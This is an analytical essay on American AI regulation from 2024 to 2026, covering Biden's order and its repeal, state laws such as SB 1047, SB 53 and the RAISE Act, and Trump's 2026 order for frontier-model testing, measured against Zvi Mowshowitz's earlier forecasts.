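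This objection is serious but not decisive. If Congress later cancelled a state safety law, California would be back where it started, but the law would have applied in the meantime. State laws might also help to produce a good federal one, since companies that want a single set of rules may accept some duties in exchange. The main risk is to other state laws, because a backlash against SB 1047 could also have eliminated state rules on, say, deepfakes or discrimination that had nothing to do with the largest models.

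### How the states fared

SB 1047 failed because Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September 2024, not because of pre-emption. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz's argument had not allowed for a state failing to act even when one party controlled its government and the legislature had passed the bill comfortably.

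In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and others tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI-specific regulations for ten years. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that most people had expected Senate rules on budget bills to block the moratorium, but for a while it looked as if it might pass. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Mowshowitz called the removal a victory but warned that the moratorium's supporters might try again.

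Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Unlike SB 1047, the bill Mowshowitz had been defending, it does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, so it is much closer to a state replacement for the order's reporting requirement.

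Trump tried again to stop such laws in December 2025, this time with an executive order. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws*, from the think tank CSIS, discussed the legal and political challenges the order was likely to face. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus described one source of political trouble, a split within Trump's own party between Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists.

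Despite the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, so Trump's main means of stopping them were court challenges and the threat of withholding broadband money.

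## What repeal changed, compared with what Mowshowitz expected

On 11 July 2024 Mowshowitz called repeal likely and told readers not to expect a federal law to replace the order. A week later he sounded less sure, writing that Trump's AI policy "could go either way" and holding out hope for the continuity that Todd Young had forecast. He thought it would be very like Trump to tell a wealthy interest group what it wanted to hear, collect its money and support, and then do little. He also thought Trump would probably adapt as the public came to care about AI, or as events forced him to. But he predicted "a very rough 2028" for the Republicans if Trump polarised the issue and made them the pro-AI party.

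In October, he added a smaller forecast about Biden's memo on AI and national security. The table shows how all his forecasts stood in early December 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2024 | Trump will probably cancel the order | Right |
| 11 July 2024 | No federal law will replace it | Right so far |
| 18 July 2024 | Policy could go either way, and the pledge may be mostly talk | Too vague to judge |
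| 18 July 2024 | Trump will probably adapt to public opinion or to events | Right, though he wavered |
| 18 July 2024 | If the Republicans become the pro-AI party, they will have a very rough 2028 | Still open |
| October 2024 | Trump will mostly not keep Biden's memo | Too vague to judge |

None of these forecasts is plainly wrong, partly because Mowshowitz hedged so much and gave no probabilities. The two July forecasts that are easiest to mark as right were also the safest, since Trump was the favourite and could keep his promise with a signature, and few people expected Congress to act soon. It took more insight to see that a candidate promising to scrap Biden's order might later want some oversight of his own.

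### Trump's first week

Trump kept the pledge on inauguration day, revoking the order in a single document that cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. Including the order in a long list fits Mowshowitz's theory that Trump objected to it mainly because it was Biden's, though a president in a hurry to keep his promises might have done the same.

Three days later Trump signed a short replacement. Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) quotes the order's main policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. Three of Trump's advisers had to review everything the government had done under Biden's order for conflicts with this policy. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days and new guidance on how agencies use AI, but he did not ask companies to report anything.

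It wasn't clear at first how much of Biden's work would survive the review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* set out several possibilities. Trump might keep the aim of national security leadership but cut the regulatory and reporting requirements, or he might repeal Biden's policies without replacing them, which would have left each department to work out its own approach to adopting AI.

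The work inside agencies held up fairly well. Agencies had already appointed chief AI officers and published plans for complying with Biden's rules, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). Former Biden officials worried that agencies would lack guidance, since a memo from the White House budget office had set the guardrails. But in April 2025 the budget office issued a new version, which kept the chief AI officers and still required extra safeguards for high-impact uses.

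Repeal ended the reporting requirement. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #100*, written that first week, still considered its compute threshold the most important part of the order. He had seen several people claim, correctly, that this was the part that would end, because the government had already carried out most of the rest. The Commerce Department had never finished its reporting rule, so Trump's officials had no regulation to undo.

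After the repeal, a company that began a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in February 2025 had no duty under the order to tell the federal government about the run, its security or its red-team results. It could still share this information voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to do.

Mowshowitz wrote that if the requirement ended, he would consider the case for letting the federal government handle AI "definitively tested and found incorrect". That goes too far, because the repeal didn't show that a federal statute would fail; Congress had never passed one. The repeal in Trump's first week did show that an executive order is a poor way to impose a lasting duty, as the history of such orders already suggested. It also supports his narrower point that California could not safely rely on Biden's order and drop its own bill.

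### From AISI to CAISI

Mowshowitz was much less definite about the AI Safety Institute. In October 2024 Biden issued a memo on AI and national security that made the institute the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. In *AI #88*, Mowshowitz noted that all this was voluntary and asked what officials planned to do when Meta said no. He expected Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, to keep most of the memo if she won. He wrote, "If it's Trump, not so much," but didn't say which parts Trump would drop.

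About a week after the election, Mowshowitz discussed Trump at more length in *Zvi's POV*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, and described how things might go very badly or very well. In the bad version, Trump would cancel the order without really replacing it, sabotage AISI and encourage open models in dangerous ways. Mowshowitz especially feared that Republicans would come to see every attempt to make AI safe as "woke" and oppose it by instinct. In the good version, Trump would reissue nearly the same order without the passages Republicans disliked, and his officials would edit NIST's and AISI's safety standards in the same way.

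These were only possibilities, and he did not predict in the interview or in *AI #88* whether the institute would survive, so what happened to it doesn't show that he was right or wrong.

The outcome was mixed. Trump's repeal was close to the bad version, since the replacement order contained nothing like section 4.2. AISI survived, though the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the replacement order did not address its future. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre kept the job of arranging voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

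The action plan Trump had asked for, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. It tasked CAISI with evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI risk management framework. These edits closely match the ones Mowshowitz had imagined in his good version. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which had been part of his bad version, although he had acknowledged that some open models are useful.

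Mowshowitz thought the proposals in Trump's AI Action Plan were far better than the rhetoric around them, and he titled his post *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He wasn't the only one surprised, judging by Transformer's headline, *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*.

In December 2024, Axios suggested that repeal would be closer to a rebrand. That describes AISI well and fits much of the agencies' internal work, but it doesn't fit the reporting requirement.

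### The model that changed the policy

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, alarmed national security officials. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the government vetoed some of the company's attempts to add more. In May, Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who got "the most powerful model in the world" and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

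The administration was also considering government review of powerful models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as a Biden-era idea that Trump's own officials had once mocked. That description fits AISI's voluntary agreements better than Biden's order, which only required reports.

Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* (2026) describes how the White House planned to hold a signing for the AI testing order on a Thursday in May, but Trump cancelled it because he worried that the order was too burdensome. David Sacks, formerly his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had lobbied against it, as had Elon Musk. For several days the order seemed unlikely to be signed. Trump signed it on 2 June with one main change, which cut the maximum period of government access to a model from 90 days to 30.

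Under the order, agencies had two months to design a classified test of a model's hacking ability, which would determine whether the model counted as a "covered frontier model". They also had to set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government secure, confidential access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Mowshowitz noticed that this period ends when the model is shared with partners rather than when it is released to the public. During that period, the scheme might shut out independent testers such as METR, or the British government's AI institute.

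Trump's officials want the model itself, whereas Biden required only information about it. But Biden's rule was compulsory, and its threshold was public. It also covered biological weapons and models that can copy themselves, while Trump's scheme covers only hacking.

Critics disagreed about whether the scheme would stay voluntary. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought the order would make licensing easier to introduce. He also objected that the test for which models were covered was classified, because most staff at AI companies have no security clearance and wouldn't know whether it applied to the model they were training. He joked that officials had classified it to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations. Neil Chilson, who had objected to section 4.2 of Biden's order, was less critical. He welcomed the clause ruling out licences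 and thought the order might improve on the informal pressure companies already faced. But he warned that it set no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, which could let officials favour some companies over others.

Mowshowitz dismissed the disclaimer about licensing. He called the scheme a "de facto mandatory" system of permission, because no leading company could safely refuse the president. That argument almost answers his own question about Meta. In 2024 he had answered Andreessen by pointing out that Biden's order contained no limits, but here he argued that the text hardly mattered. He had a reason to think so, since the government had already blocked some access to Mythos without any such order. Still, if officials can make a voluntary scheme compulsory by pressuring companies, Thierer's fear of "back-door" regulation deserved more attention than Mowshowitz gave it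 in his reply to the podcast. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights likewise thought that the section containing the disclaimer also set up part of what a mandatory system would need.

Mowshowitz also worried about who would do the testing. The order seemed to him to give the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, feared that foreign customers would distrust American models that had first passed through a spy agency, and wanted to rely on CAISI, a civilian body that is open by design. Mowshowitz agreed that CAISI should run the tests but was unsure whether it would get the money it needed.

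He nevertheless preferred the order to doing nothing. He regretted the missed chance to regulate in a way that was harder to abuse, such as SB 1047 or "the frontier parts of the Biden EO". He also asked what the next president would do with these powers in 2029. Sacks had reassured critics that Trump would not let the scheme grow into a licensing system, but Trump's successor could sign a different order as easily as Trump had cancelled Biden's.

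### Whether Trump adapted

Mowshowitz was right that Trump would adapt. Of the two possible causes he gave, the evidence mostly favours AI's growing capabilities over public opinion. Voters had been wary of AI for years without making Trump regulate it, but the White House acted after Mythos. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to treat them as a matter of national security, whatever their leaders think of regulation. "Inevitable" seems too strong for an order that Trump refused to sign a few days earlier, but the explanation fits the timing.

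Mowshowitz had also written that Trump was very good at noticing when circumstances change. By May 2026, he was saying that events had "dragged, kicking and screaming" the administration into admitting that catastrophic risks are real. Trump adapted, but with less foresight than Mowshowitz had expected.

The new order was still a large change for an administration whose vice president had told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a contrast Transformer draws. The size of the change depends on which models the order covers. Sacks said it was meant only for models like Mythos that mark a real leap in hacking ability, and that overseeing every new model would chill free speech and innovation. If he is right, the government will rarely use the scheme. Mowshowitz read the order differently, pointing out that even Anthropic's step from Opus 4.7 to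 Opus 4.8 had brought a substantial gain in hacking ability.

Trump seems willing to have officials inspect dangerous models, but not to impose binding rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that uncertainty was a central concern for the industry, because without clear rules a company may have to deal with personalities and politics as much as with policy. Repeal had removed a written duty with a published threshold, which reduced the paperwork required of companies but also left them less sure what the government might want.

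### Congress and 2028

By June 2026 Congress had still not passed a law to fill the gap. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts complained, in a statement Mowshowitz quoted, that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. She wanted the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits. Ball agreed that frontier models needed a federal law, but thought it should override state rules. Even Ted Cruz, who had tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, said in response to Trump's order that it was now Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk.

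After the election, Mowshowitz suggested that a law might pass more easily under Trump, because Democrats would vote for a Republican bill while Republicans would have opposed anything from a Democratic president. No law has passed, so his more pessimistic assumption from July 2024 has held up better so far. That assumption could still prove wrong, since he set no date for it, and a law like the one Trahan wants would do more than Biden's order did.

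The forecast about 2028 depends on whether Trump makes the Republicans the pro-AI party, and so far he has only partly done so. His order against state AI laws, the subject of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, is a step in that direction. But Platformer cites reports that his officials were also pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, which they wouldn't have needed to do if the whole party agreed with them. Since June 2026, Republican candidates can also cite Trump's own testing scheme as evidence of caution.

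Mowshowitz would be proved right only if voters punished Republicans over AI in particular. A heavy defeat in 2028 would not be enough, because parties lose elections for many reasons.
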